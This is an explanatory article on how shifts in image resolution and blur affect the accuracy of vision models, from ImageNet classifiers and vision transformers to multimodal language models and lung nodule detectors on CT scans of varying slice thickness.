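# Shifts in image resolution and the robustness of vision models in medicine and driving

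## What effective resolution is and how it can shift

Computer vision models are neural networks that take an image and return an output such as a label for the whole picture, an outline around an organ, or a box around each pedestrian. Hospitals use them on scans and tissue slides, and carmakers use them to follow the road. The images a model receives in use often hold more or less detail than its training images, because another hospital set its scanner differently, the patient moved, or the pedestrian stood further away.

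Effective resolution is the finest detail of the scene that survives in an image, however many pixels the file contains. In everyday speech, "resolution" means the number of pixels. A resolution shift is a difference in effective resolution, or in the size at which objects appear, between a model's training images and the images it receives in use.

Enlarging a photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 gives it 49 times as many pixels but no new detail, because software computes all of them from the old ones. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects accuracy by training the same networks on full 224 × 224 images, on copies shrunk to 32 × 32, and on copies shrunk to 32 × 32 and then enlarged again. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), reached 28% of its full-detail accuracy on the small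 copies of ImageNet photographs and 72% on the enlarged ones. Enlargement helped because it brought the objects to a size that suits the network's layers, so pixel count and detail each affect accuracy. Enlarging further can reduce the gain. ResNet18, a smaller relative, classified the 32-pixel pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection with 84.6% accuracy at their original size, 92.8% after enlargement to 224 pixels and 86.8% after enlargement to 1024.

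Cameras that watch for birds of prey near wind turbines can record a bird with many more pixels than the detail they resolve. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (Nishikawa, 2026) distinguishes the side length of the network's input, the number of sensor pixels the bird covers, and the number of separate elements the optical path can resolve across it. By geometry alone, a bird with a 1.5 m wingspan covers about 287 pixels at 500 m from a strong telephoto camera, and half that at 1 km. But turbulent air leaves about 62 resolvable elements across the bird at 1 km, and only 15 or 16 when the turbulence is strong. Software can still resize the bird to 224 pixels in either case. The pixel coverage and turbulence figures are order-of-magnitude calculations from assumed conditions, not measurements.

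### Sampling, blur and the addition of blurs

The sampling interval is the distance, in the scene or the body, between neighbouring pixels or slices. For digitised tissue slides, pathologists state it in microns per pixel. It sets a hard limit on detail. A grid needs at least one pixel for a light stripe and one for the dark stripe beside it, so the finest pattern it can represent is one cycle per two pixels, the Nyquist frequency. The camera in *Hyper-sampling imaging* (2024) has pixels 20 µm wide, which limits it to 25 pairs of light and dark lines per millimetre of sensor. Its lens can resolve about 140, so the sensor can't capture most of the detail the lens delivers.

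Detail finer than the Nyquist frequency can reappear as a false, coarser pattern. This effect, called aliasing, causes the shimmer of striped shirts on television. With a reading every 20 µm, stripes at 40 line pairs per millimetre produce readings that rise and fall at the same rate as those from stripes at 10. Because each pixel averages the light over its own area, the false stripes keep a little under a quarter of the original contrast, but they cannot be identified as false from the recorded image alone. Aliasing also occurs when software shrinks a picture by dropping pixels without smoothing it first.

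Blur sets the other limit on effective resolution. The point spread function (PSF) is the patch of blur that an imaging system produces from a single point. Bauer, Volchkov and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions*, measured it directly by photographing a lit panel with 4,800 pinholes, each so small that its image should have filled less than one pixel, and recording the patch that each one produced instead. The patches differ between the centre of the picture and its corners, and they show the combined effect of the lens and camera.

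The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes the same blur in terms of contrast. It is the fraction of contrast that the system passes on at each fineness of detail *f*:

MTF(*f*) = *C*(*f*) / *C*(0), where *C* = (*I*max − *I*min) / (*I*max + *I*min)

Here *I*max and *I*min are the brightest and darkest intensities in the image of a striped pattern. Broad stripes keep almost all their contrast, while fine ones fade towards an even grey. Engineers often reduce the curve to one number, MTF50, the frequency at which half the contrast remains.

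Several things usually blur an image at once. When they act independently, their MTFs multiply, a condition that a car's windscreen and the camera behind it do not meet, as Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, showed. Multiplying MTFs amounts to smearing one PSF with the next, and the variances of the blurs (the squares of their widths) then add:

σ²(total) ≈ σ²(optics) + σ²(pixel) + σ²(motion)

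Blur widths add approximately in quadrature. The rule is not exact because real PSFs have irregular shapes and long faint tails. A pixel of width *p* contributes *p*²/12 to the sum, and steady movement over a distance *L* during the exposure contributes *L*²/12. Because the widths are squared, the largest blur dominates the sum.

In *Quantifying the effect of image compression on supervised learning applications* (2020), a microscope's PSF was 765 nm wide at half its height, both before and after image compression. That is 4.5 pixels, so each pixel covers 170 nm of the specimen. If the blur is roughly Gaussian and the measured width includes the pixel's contribution, the total variance is about 105,500 nm², of which the pixel contributes 170²/12, or about 2,400 nm². Pixels half as wide would contribute about 600 nm², reducing the total width from 765 nm to 758 nm. The image would have four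 times as many pixels but be less than 1% sharper. On the same assumptions, the 765 nm blur halves contrast at about a fifth of the original grid's Nyquist frequency. A drift of one micrometre during the exposure would widen the blur to about 1,020 nm along the direction of movement, with either pixel size.

### From the object to the network

An image passes through several stages before a network receives it, and detail can disappear at any of them.

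| Stage | What happens to detail |
|---|---|
| Object and surroundings | Distance shrinks the object in the image; movement, breathing and turbulent air smear it |
| Optics | The lens, its focus and any glass in front of it spread each point over the PSF |
| Sensor or scanner | Each pixel averages over its area, and each CT or MRI slice averages tissue through its depth (the slice thickness); detail beyond the Nyquist frequency can alias |
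| Reconstruction | A CT scanner applies a reconstruction kernel, a filter from smooth to sharp, as it turns measurements into an image; a camera's processor fills in colours and suppresses noise, and fine texture with it |
| Compression | Formats such as JPEG discard faint fine texture first and can add visible block edges |
| Resizing | Software fits the image to the network's input; shrinking discards detail, enlarging adds none |

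Detail lost at one stage does not return at the next. A sharpening filter can raise the contrast of faint patterns, along with the noise, but it cannot restore patterns whose contrast has fallen to zero. Compression may cause no measurable loss, as with the microscope. Resizing is often the stage that removes the most detail and the one developers control most fully. Reducing an image from 1024 to 256 pixels a side leaves one pixel for every sixteen in the original.

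### The forms that a resolution shift takes

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for such shifts, includes tissue slides from hospitals not in the training set and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Many things change together in these cases, including lighting, staining and the mix of subjects. A resolution shift is narrower and takes three forms: lost detail, changed apparent size and resampling artefacts.

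An image loses detail when the PSF is wider or the sampling interval is longer. A tumour stays the same size and in the same place in the image, but its edge softens or a small feature inside it disappears. The shift can also go the other way, when a model trained on smooth images receives sharp ones.

An object's apparent size can change while the image stays sharp, either because the object moves further away or because routine software resizes the image. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes the usual procedure. During training, software takes a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and resizes it to fit the network's input. At test time, it takes a central crop covering about 77%. The test crop is larger on average but has to fit the same input, so objects tend to look smaller than they did in training. *Fixing the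 train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) measured the effect on accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel inputs scored 77.0% on 224-pixel test crops and 78.4% on 288-pixel crops, where objects were closer to their size in training. At 448 pixels, objects appeared too large, and the score fell to 76.6%.

Resampling artefacts are patterns introduced by changing the pixel grid, such as aliasing, jagged edges, or halos where a filter overshoots at a boundary. Two programs can shrink the same scan to the same size but produce different pixel values if one averages neighbouring pixels and the other skips them.

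In practice these forms mix. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on photographs blurred to imitate a badly focused lens. When the shorter side of each photograph was 256 pixels, the network's five best guesses included the true label 61.0% of the time. Enlarging the same photographs to 512 pixels also enlarged the blur, and the figure fell to 22.5%. For sharp photographs, it was about 91% at both sizes.

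### The scores

The score a researcher picks affects how much a resolution shift appears to harm a model's performance. Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly. Top-5 accuracy, used in the VGG-16 figures, counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their two areas. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the shared area by the total area the two outlines cover, then averages the result over object classes. Mean average precision (mAP) is used for detectors, which draw boxes around objects. It summarises how many boxes are correct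 and how many objects the detector found across all confidence thresholds, averaged over classes. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its success rate, so a model that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time is off by 20 points.

### Information loss and train-test mismatch

Accuracy can fall on blurred or coarse images for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Part of the drop may be information loss, which means the images no longer contain detail that the task needs, so no model could do better. Part may also be train-test mismatch, where the detail is still there but in a form the model never learned to use. Suitable training could recover the accuracy lost to mismatch.

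Retraining a model on degraded images helps separate the effect of mismatch from that of information loss. The accuracy it recovers on those images had been lost to mismatch, and the remaining gap from the original model's accuracy on sharp images is an estimate of information loss. Vasiljevic and colleagues made this comparison for their strongest defocus blur. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.9% on sharp images to 61.0% on blurred ones, then rose to 88.4% after three further passes through a training set with that blur. Mismatch therefore accounted for about 27 of the 30 points lost. The retrained network also scored only 16.1% on sharp photographs, which missing information cannot explain because they contain more detail than the blurred ones.

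Segmentation, the task of outlining objects pixel by pixel, fared worse in the same study. The mIoU fell from 70.0% to 23.1% with blur and recovered only to 43.0% after retraining. This makes sense, since a blurred object's boundary is harder to locate than the object is to name. But the model was retrained on a mixture of sharp and blurred images, which also slightly lowered its score on sharp images, so the blur itself probably destroyed less than the remaining 27-point gap suggests.

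The comparison works only if the test images stay the same while the training changes. *WILDS* makes this point about shifts in general, using photographs of wheat fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count, so a low score in a new region does not by itself show that a model failed to adapt. The fair comparison is with a model whose training set included images from the new region. On the wheat photographs, such a model scored 63.3%, while a model trained without those images scored 49.6%.

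Even a careful retraining experiment can give a misleading estimate of how much information low-resolution images have lost. Nishikawa's ResNet50 distinguished six raptor species with about 92% accuracy at 224 pixels. When the images were reduced to 16 pixels a side and enlarged back to 224, its accuracy fell to 24%, not far above the 17% expected by chance. Versions trained on 16-pixel images reached 72%. The remaining 20-point gap may not all be information loss, because the retrained networks received 16 × 16 inputs without enlargement, and Richter and colleagues had found that small inputs themselves reduce accuracy. Nishikawa therefore presents the figures as a comparison of two pipelines. Training on the degraded images after enlarging them to 224 pixels would be a cleaner test of information loss.

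The choice of network also matters. At 32 pixels a side, the retrained ResNet50 reached 80%. DINOv2-L, a much larger network pretrained on unlabelled images, reached 84% after retraining and about 4 points more without it. Retraining at low resolution may have damaged what DINOv2-L had already learned, though Nishikawa did not test this. The images evidently still contained much of the information that ResNet50 missed, so the gap that remains after retraining is an upper limit on information loss.

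The effect of losing detail also depends on the task. According to *LR0.FM* (2025), accuracy first drops at 64 × 64 pixels for general-purpose models that classify images into categories they were not trained on, but no single threshold holds for every task. In *CHAMMI-75* (2025), reducing images of single cells from 1024 to 256 pixels a side lowered the score by less than one point on one test of where proteins sit in the cell and by about three points on another. The largest loss was in an average that gives rare classes equal weight.

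Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026), in *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, put this dependence into mathematics. They write a high-resolution image as its low-resolution version plus a residual, *x*ₕ = *x*ₗ + *x*ᵣ, and ask how much further the full image would shift a model's parameters if it joined the training set. To a first approximation, the ratio of the two influences lies between (1 − *r*)² and (1 + *r*)², where

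*r*² = *x*ᵣᵀ Σ *x*ᵣ / σₗ²

The matrix Σ describes how much each pixel's effect on the model's error varies between plausible versions of the model, and σₗ² is the variance of the error on the low-resolution image. *r* can therefore be near zero even when the residual is large, if the residual consists of texture that has little effect on the error, while losing a few pixels at the edge of a lesion can make *r* large. The result is about the value of training images and assumes that the error changes almost linearly with small changes in the pixels.

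## How vision networks respond when resolution changes

Train-test mismatch arises because a network's basic units have a fixed size in pixels. The two main families, convolutional networks and vision transformers, use different units, but in both, the units stay the same size when an image has less detail or larger objects than the training images.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional filter is a small grid of learned weights, often 3 × 3 pixels. Its output is high where the pixels beneath it resemble its weights. When an object moves across the picture, the outputs move with it and otherwise change little. When the object doubles in size, a corner or bit of texture may no longer fit under the filter, and the outputs do not change predictably. The network has to learn each size from training images that show the object at that size. A filter that matches a sharp edge also gives a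 weaker output when blur spreads that edge over several pixels.

Later layers work on coarser grids. ResNet-50 halves the grid five times, so a 224-pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 map with 2,048 features at each position. The network then averages each feature over the map and passes the 2,048 averages to a classifier. Averaging lets the network accept images of other sizes, but the averages change with image size. With a 64-pixel input, the map has only 2 × 2 positions, so each average covers 4 values instead of 49. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* found that the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8% at this size, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The classifier had been trained on a much narrower range of values. A 448-pixel input shifted the averages in the opposite direction.

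Input sizes not divisible by 32 add a smaller error because the filters' steps miss a strip at the image's edge. When the researchers enlarged the input one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped sharply just past 256 pixels.

Halving the grid also halves the Nyquist frequency, so fine feature patterns can alias inside the network unless it smooths them first. Early designs smoothed them by averaging neighbouring values. Later designs often take the largest value instead, because this gave better accuracy. However, *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021), a study of how researchers score image generators, cites more recent networks in which smoothing improved performance.

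### Why a larger test image can raise accuracy

ResNet-50's gain of 1.4 points at 288 pixels, above its training size of 224, came mostly from the random crops in its training. For a square photograph, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* gives the ratio between an object's apparent size at test time and in training as

*r*(test) / *r*(train) = σ × *K*(image) / *K*(train)

Here σ is the side of the random training crop as a fraction of the photograph's side, and *K*(train) is the size of the training input, 224 pixels. *K*(image) is the size to which software resizes the whole photograph at test time before cutting out the centre, usually about 256 pixels. For the usual random crops, σ lies between 0.28 and 1 and averages about 0.71. The ratio therefore averages about 0.80, and at the extreme an object looks only a third as large at test time as it did in training. Enlarging the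 test image by a factor of 1.25 (1/0.80) corrects the average difference. This raises the test input from 224 to 280 pixels, close to the 288 at which the network scored best.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When a ResNet-50 was trained at 224 pixels with fixed-size crops, larger test images raised its accuracy by at most 0.6 points, to 75.2% at 256 pixels. At 384 pixels its accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 77.7% for the network trained on random crops. Random cropping creates a mismatch in average size, but it also trains the network on many sizes.

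The researchers also trained networks at several sizes and tested each one at all of them. These are the percentages of ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 labelled correctly:

| Test size | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
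| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

The network trained at 224 pixels scored 47.6 points lower on 64-pixel images than on 224-pixel images. Training at 64 pixels recovered 33.8 of those points, so that part of the drop came from the mismatch between training and test resolution. Information loss explains at most the other 13.8 points. Some of that remainder may come from the smaller grid, because the researchers did not enlarge the small images again.

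Much of the mismatch appears to arise before the network's final layers. Retraining only the classifier and the last normalisation layer, which rescales the features to a standard range, raised the score on 64-pixel images from 29.4% to 41.7%. This recovered about 12 of the 34 recoverable percentage points, which suggests that the rest depends on earlier filters that had learned from larger objects. The same retraining worked better for large images, raising the score at 384 pixels from 77.7% to 79.0%. Correcting the overall distribution of the averages with a formula, without retraining, did not raise accuracy.

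*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* found that training one network on several input sizes in parallel tends to raise accuracy at the high resolutions and lower it at the lowest. Both effects weakened when the researchers reduced the difference in apparent object size between training and testing, so the effects came partly from object size rather than detail. Changing the input size alone can also make a network considerably more robust to shifts unrelated to resolution.

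### Resizing software

To shrink an image without aliasing, software must average over a window that widens with the reduction factor. The Python imaging library PIL does this. When Parmar and colleagues compared common libraries in 2021, the default functions in OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow used a fixed-width window, and on large reductions their output was close to the result of dropping pixels. Whether a function called "bilinear" widened its window depended on the library.

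One study measured the effect on a network by shrinking the same face photographs from 1024 to 299 pixels with different functions and passing them through Inception-V3, a convolutional network. It used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the network's features for two sets of images and is zero when the sets are identical. Compared with photographs resized by PIL's bicubic function, the FID was 0.64 for PIL's bilinear function, 4.36 for PyTorch's bilinear function and 7.43 for dropping pixels. The distance for PyTorch's function was larger than the 2.98 between real faces and those generated by StyleGAN2, a strong image generator.

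JPEG compression had an even larger effect on smaller images. Saving 256-pixel faces at PIL's default JPEG quality gave an FID of about 21, although people could hardly see a difference. FID measures a shift in features, which may not change a classifier's label, so these figures don't measure lost accuracy. But they show that a developer who trains with one library and deploys with another can introduce a shift even when the camera or scanner stays the same. Using the same anti-aliased resizing function in training and deployment avoids this shift.

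### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks that each combine information from across the image. With 16 × 16 patches, a 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens and a 448 × 448 image gives 784. An object that doubles in width and height therefore covers four times as many tokens, and each token holds a smaller part of it.

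The blocks have no built-in record of where each patch came from, so the model adds a position embedding, a set of numbers that marks the patch's place. In the original design, the model learns one embedding for each cell of a fixed grid. A larger image has more cells than the model has embeddings, so developers have to interpolate between the existing ones. Newer designs often calculate positions by a rule that extends to grids of any size.

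Many systems avoid the issue by resizing every image to one input size. This keeps the number of tokens constant, but a low-resolution image supplies less detail to each token. If a system enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224, each 16×16 patch covers about 2.3 original pixels in each direction. A 16×16 image has only 256 pixels for 196 tokens, or about 1.3 per token, so most patches contain a smooth gradient with no visible edge or texture.

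### Loss of detail in models trained on images and text

*LR0.FM* tested 66 versions of these general-purpose models, from 10 families, on 15 datasets ranging from everyday objects to satellite images and aircraft types. The models, which have learned to match pictures with text, classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", one set for each label, and choosing the closest match. The researchers used bicubic interpolation to shrink each image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side, then enlarged it to the model's usual input size. Objects therefore kept their apparent size, and the number of tokens did not change. The published code resizes the pictures with PIL, so aliasing probably had little effect.

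EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 is a vision transformer with 150 million parameters (learned numerical values). The table shows its mean accuracy over the 15 datasets, alone and with the remedy that the researchers developed:

| Detail in the image (pixels a side) | Original model, % | With low-resolution tokens, % |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| 128 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 64 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
| 32 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
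| 16 | 28.1 | 31.3 |

This model lost 4.4 points when the detail was reduced to 64 pixels, whereas ResNet-50 lost 47.6 when it received 64-pixel images without enlargement. The models and datasets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the large gap suggests that small objects and altered feature averages harmed ResNet-50 far more than the missing detail did.

Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. CLIP is an early and widely used family of image-text models. At 32 pixels, a CLIP transformer with 150 million parameters kept on average 53% of its full-resolution accuracy, and one with 428 million kept 63%. But CLIP's convolutional versions kept less than these two transformers, and even the largest, with 623 million parameters, kept 44%. On *LR0.FM*'s own weighted robustness score, the larger transformer also fell slightly behind the smaller one at 16 pixels.

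Robustness also depended on the training data, though not mainly on its quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of image-text pairs, were generally more robust than those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than several models trained on far fewer. The researchers attribute this to data quality, but they did not analyse the collections in detail, so it is unclear which property of the data helps.

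They also found that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, reduced robustness in two model families, ALBEF and BLIP. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests largely on satellite images and aircraft types. Several ALBEF and BLIP versions identified only about 3% to 7% of aircraft even at full resolution, where guessing would give 1%. Models built for larger inputs were also less robust. At 32 pixels, the 336-pixel version of CLIP's 428-million-parameter transformer kept 61% of its accuracy, while the 224-pixel version kept 63%. The researchers suspect this is because a small picture must be enlarged more to fill a larger input.

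### Early layers and low-resolution tokens

*LR0.FM* compared the features in each layer of EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 for low-resolution and full-resolution images. The features differed most in the early layers and were more alike in the deeper ones. This fits how a transformer works, since its first layers work directly on patches that have lost their texture, while deeper layers represent broader properties of the scene, some of which survive. Many of the models' errors were near misses, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle. But similar deep features do not guarantee a correct label. At 16 and 32 pixels, the model's final features for different foods overlapped so much that the classes became hard to separate.

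The remedy leaves the trained model unchanged and adds learned corrections called low-resolution tokens. The model adds one correction to each image token at the start and again before every block, which increases the number of parameters by 1% to 4%. To train the corrections, the researchers used an image generator to produce 30 pictures for each of 7,000 captions, then shrank the pictures to random sizes between 16 and 128 pixels. The original model processed the sharp version of each picture, and training adjusted the corrections until the modified model gave similar features for both the sharp and the shrunken versions. The procedure needs no labels and used none of the 15 test datasets.

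At 16 pixels, the corrections raised the accuracy of EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 by 3.2 points and that of MetaCLIP, another transformer of the same size, from 23.4% to 30.2%. At full resolution, they lowered MetaCLIP's accuracy by 1.5 points. Corrections that began in the early layers worked best. At 16 pixels, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 kept 42.4% of its full-resolution accuracy with these early corrections, 38.4% when corrections began only after block 11, and 38.0% with none.

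Retraining the last four blocks instead reduced the figure to 31.1%. Nishikawa's DINOv2-L, a large pretrained network, had also lost accuracy after retraining on small bird images. But low-resolution features do not deviate most in the last blocks, so the 31.1% result does not rule out gains from carefully retraining the early ones.

Super-resolution, in which a second network enlarges the picture and fills in plausible detail, gave lower accuracy than ordinary enlargement. In this comparison, which used slightly different preprocessing, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 scored 25.0% at 16 pixels and 51.2% at 32 with ordinary enlargement. Five super-resolution methods lowered these scores to between 8.8% and 20.9% at 16 pixels and between 26.9% and 48.0% at 32. The four methods also tested at 128 pixels reduced accuracy there by 3 to 9 points. A super-resolution network fills in missing detail using patterns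 learned from other pictures, and if that detail is wrong, the classifier receives incorrect detail instead of blur.

The low-resolution tokens give only a minimum for how much of the loss comes from mismatch rather than missing information. At 16 pixels, at least 3.2 of the 41.5 points that EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 lost came from mismatch, because the tokens' corrections recovered them from the same images. For MetaCLIP, the minimum is 6.8 of 46.0 points. The true share could be much larger, since the corrections change few parameters and were learned from artificial images. Retraining recovered far more for Nishikawa's ResNet50, although that model had to distinguish only six species. At 64 pixels, there is little loss of either kind. These experiments do not show how much of the remaining loss at 16 pixels better training could recover.

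### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which give text answers to questions about images, now often accept images of many sizes. Their image encoders, which turn an image into tokens, do this in two main ways. Native-resolution encoders, such as the one in Qwen2.5-VL, process the image at its own size, so larger images produce more tokens. Tiled encoders cut a large image into pieces of a standard size and usually add a small overview of the whole.

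Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Res-Bench*, tested eight such models on 1,200 questions. They shrank every image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1344 pixels on the longer side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at four of these sizes for seven of the models:

| Model | Encoder | 112 | 448 | 896 | 1344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 36.2 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 36.9 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
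| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 42.0 | 51.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | tiled | 40.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | tiled | 36.3 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 42.3 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | proprietary | 42.0 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |

Like ResNet-50, these models lose accuracy on small images. At larger sizes, their accuracy mostly levels off, with dips of a point or two, whereas ResNet-50's accuracy clearly peaked near one input size and declined above it. With 1,200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so many of the dips could be due to chance. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the results may not hold for current encoders.

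Li and colleagues conclude that native encoders reach higher peak accuracy and tiled ones are more robust. The robustness finding depends on their measure, which adds up every change in accuracy from one image size to the next and so counts a steady gain from added detail as instability. MiniCPM-o-2.6 improved or held level at every step, yet its total of 0.222 was almost the same as Kimi-VL's 0.226. Qwen2.5-VL had the worst total, 0.299, but declines made up only 0.031 of it. The comparison covers only two native and three tiled models, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

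The task made a larger difference than the type of encoder. Between 112 and 1344 pixels, the fitted trend across the models rose by about 2 points for questions about the general content of a picture and by about 46 points for reading text in images. A model may therefore describe a shrunken scene correctly but be unable to read a sign in it.

Larger inputs bring more tokens as well as more detail. To separate the two, Li and colleagues added blank borders to small images, which increased the number of tokens but added no information. Qwen2.5-VL's score on 224-pixel images rose from 44.5% to 45.3% when borders brought them to 672 pixels, but fell to 43.4% at 1232 pixels. On 448-pixel images, the best border added 2.1 points. The number of tokens seems to matter a little, but far less than real detail. Images that were 448 pixels before padding scored 8.7 points higher than those that were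 224.

Super-resolution helped in this test, unlike in *LR0.FM*. Enlarging 224-pixel images to 448 with DiffIR, a super-resolution network, raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%, still well short of the 53.2% for real 448-pixel images. One likely reason for the difference is that the network has to fill in much less missing detail in a 224-pixel image than in a 16-pixel one. Another is that *LR0.FM* compared super-resolution with ordinary enlargement, while Li and colleagues compared it with images left small. Part of their gain may have come from making the objects larger, as it did when Richter and colleagues enlarged small photographs for ResNet50.

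Training on mixed resolutions addresses mismatch more directly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on spatial reasoning questions with images of many sizes. Its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and its total change in accuracy across sizes fell slightly, from 0.224 to 0.220. Most of the improvement came in the category closest to the training questions, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7%, while three of the other five categories declined slightly. Because the comparison was with the model before fine-tuning, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing resolutions. Measuring that would require a second model fine-tuned on the same questions at a single image size.

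## Scanner settings in CT, MRI and X-ray imaging

Hospital staff set much of a medical image's effective resolution before any software resizes it. They choose the slice thickness and reconstruction kernel in CT, the size of the voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) in MRI, and the detector in X-ray imaging. These choices differ between hospitals, and often between two scans of the same patient.

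### CT slices and partial volume

A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles and computes a stack of slices. Each slice usually has 512 × 512 pixels. If a slice shows a region 365 mm wide, each pixel is 0.71 mm wide. Larger patients need a wider region, so their pixels are larger. Resolution through the stack is often much coarser. A 5 mm slice averages tissue over a depth about seven times the width of a 0.71 mm pixel.

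Slice thickness in CT is largely chosen during processing, because software can reconstruct the same measurements at different thicknesses. *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible* (2019) reconstructed the raw data of 23 chest scans with 10 kernels at 8 thicknesses, from 0.6 to 5 mm. Thin slices show more detail but are noisier because each uses fewer X-ray photons. All else equal, a 1 mm slice has about 2.2 (√5) times the noise of a 5 mm slice. Thin slices also take up more storage, so hospitals often archive only thick ones.

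Lung cancer screening programmes mostly use thin slices. *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, a worldwide survey, found slice thicknesses from 0.625 to 1.50 mm, though reconstruction kernels varied greatly. Slice thickness varies more in ordinary hospital scans. In *CT-based AI system for quantitative and integrated management*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected chest scans of patients with lung failure from six hospitals, with slices 0.6 to 5 mm thick.

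A thick slice weakens small objects by averaging them with the tissue above and below, which radiologists call the partial volume effect. CT brightness has a fixed scale, Hounsfield units (HU), on which air is −1000 and water is 0. Take a solid nodule at 50 HU in lung tissue at −850 HU, a contrast of 900 HU. If the nodule is 4 mm across and lies wholly inside a 5 mm slice, the line through its centre crosses 4 mm of nodule and 1 mm of lung:

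0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−850) = −130 HU

The contrast with the surrounding lung is now 720 HU at the nodule's centre, or 80% of the original. It is lower elsewhere because a round nodule is thinner away from its centre. One millimetre from the centre, the nodule is about 3.5 mm deep and keeps 69% of the original contrast.

If the boundary between two slices cuts the nodule in half, each slice keeps at most 40% of the contrast, and the brightest pixel is −490 HU. This loss of contrast can change the diagnosis as well as make the nodule harder to see. *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) classed a nodule as ground-glass, a hazy patch that still contains air, when none of its voxels exceeded −450 HU, so the solid nodule in this example would count as ground-glass. With 1 mm slices, at least three slices would show its centre at full contrast.

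With thick slices, each nodule also appears in fewer images. A 6 mm nodule spans about six 1 mm slices but shows clearly in only one or two 5 mm slices, with perhaps a faint trace in the next. A detector that relies on nodules being round in all three dimensions then has little information to distinguish them from blood vessels, since a vessel cut crosswise also looks like a disc in a single slice.

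### Nodule detection at different slice thicknesses

Several researchers have tested lung nodule detectors on the same patients at more than one slice thickness. In *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, Higashibori, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025) reconstructed scans of 63 patients at 5, 1 and 0.25 mm and ran a commercial Fujifilm detector on each version. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran Coreline Soft's software on 300 screening scans at 1 and 2 mm. In *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, Soliman (2026) ran RetinaNet, an open-source convolutional detector, on 154 scans and on simulated versions with thicker slices. In *Performance analysis of a computer-aided detection system for lung nodules in CT*, Narayanan, Hardie and Kebede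 (2018) averaged neighbouring slices of 1.25 mm scans to make thicker ones, and trained a separate version of their detector for each thickness. Their detector predates deep learning in this field and uses hand-designed measurements of shape and brightness.

The table gives sensitivity, the percentage of real nodules that each detector found:

| Detector | 1 or 1.25 mm | 2 to 3 mm | 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
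| Fujifilm | 91.5 | not tested | 79.8 |
| Coreline | 87.4 | 83.8 | not tested |
| RetinaNet | 84.8 | 82.4 | 71.6 |
| Hand-designed, retrained at each thickness | 71.6 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The last row averages sensitivity over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10 per scan, and the nodules differ from row to row, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. Those changes are similar across rows. Going from about 1 mm to 2 or 3 mm lowered sensitivity by at most 4 points, and Mao and colleagues could not distinguish their drop from chance. Going to 5 mm lowered it by 10 to 13 points.

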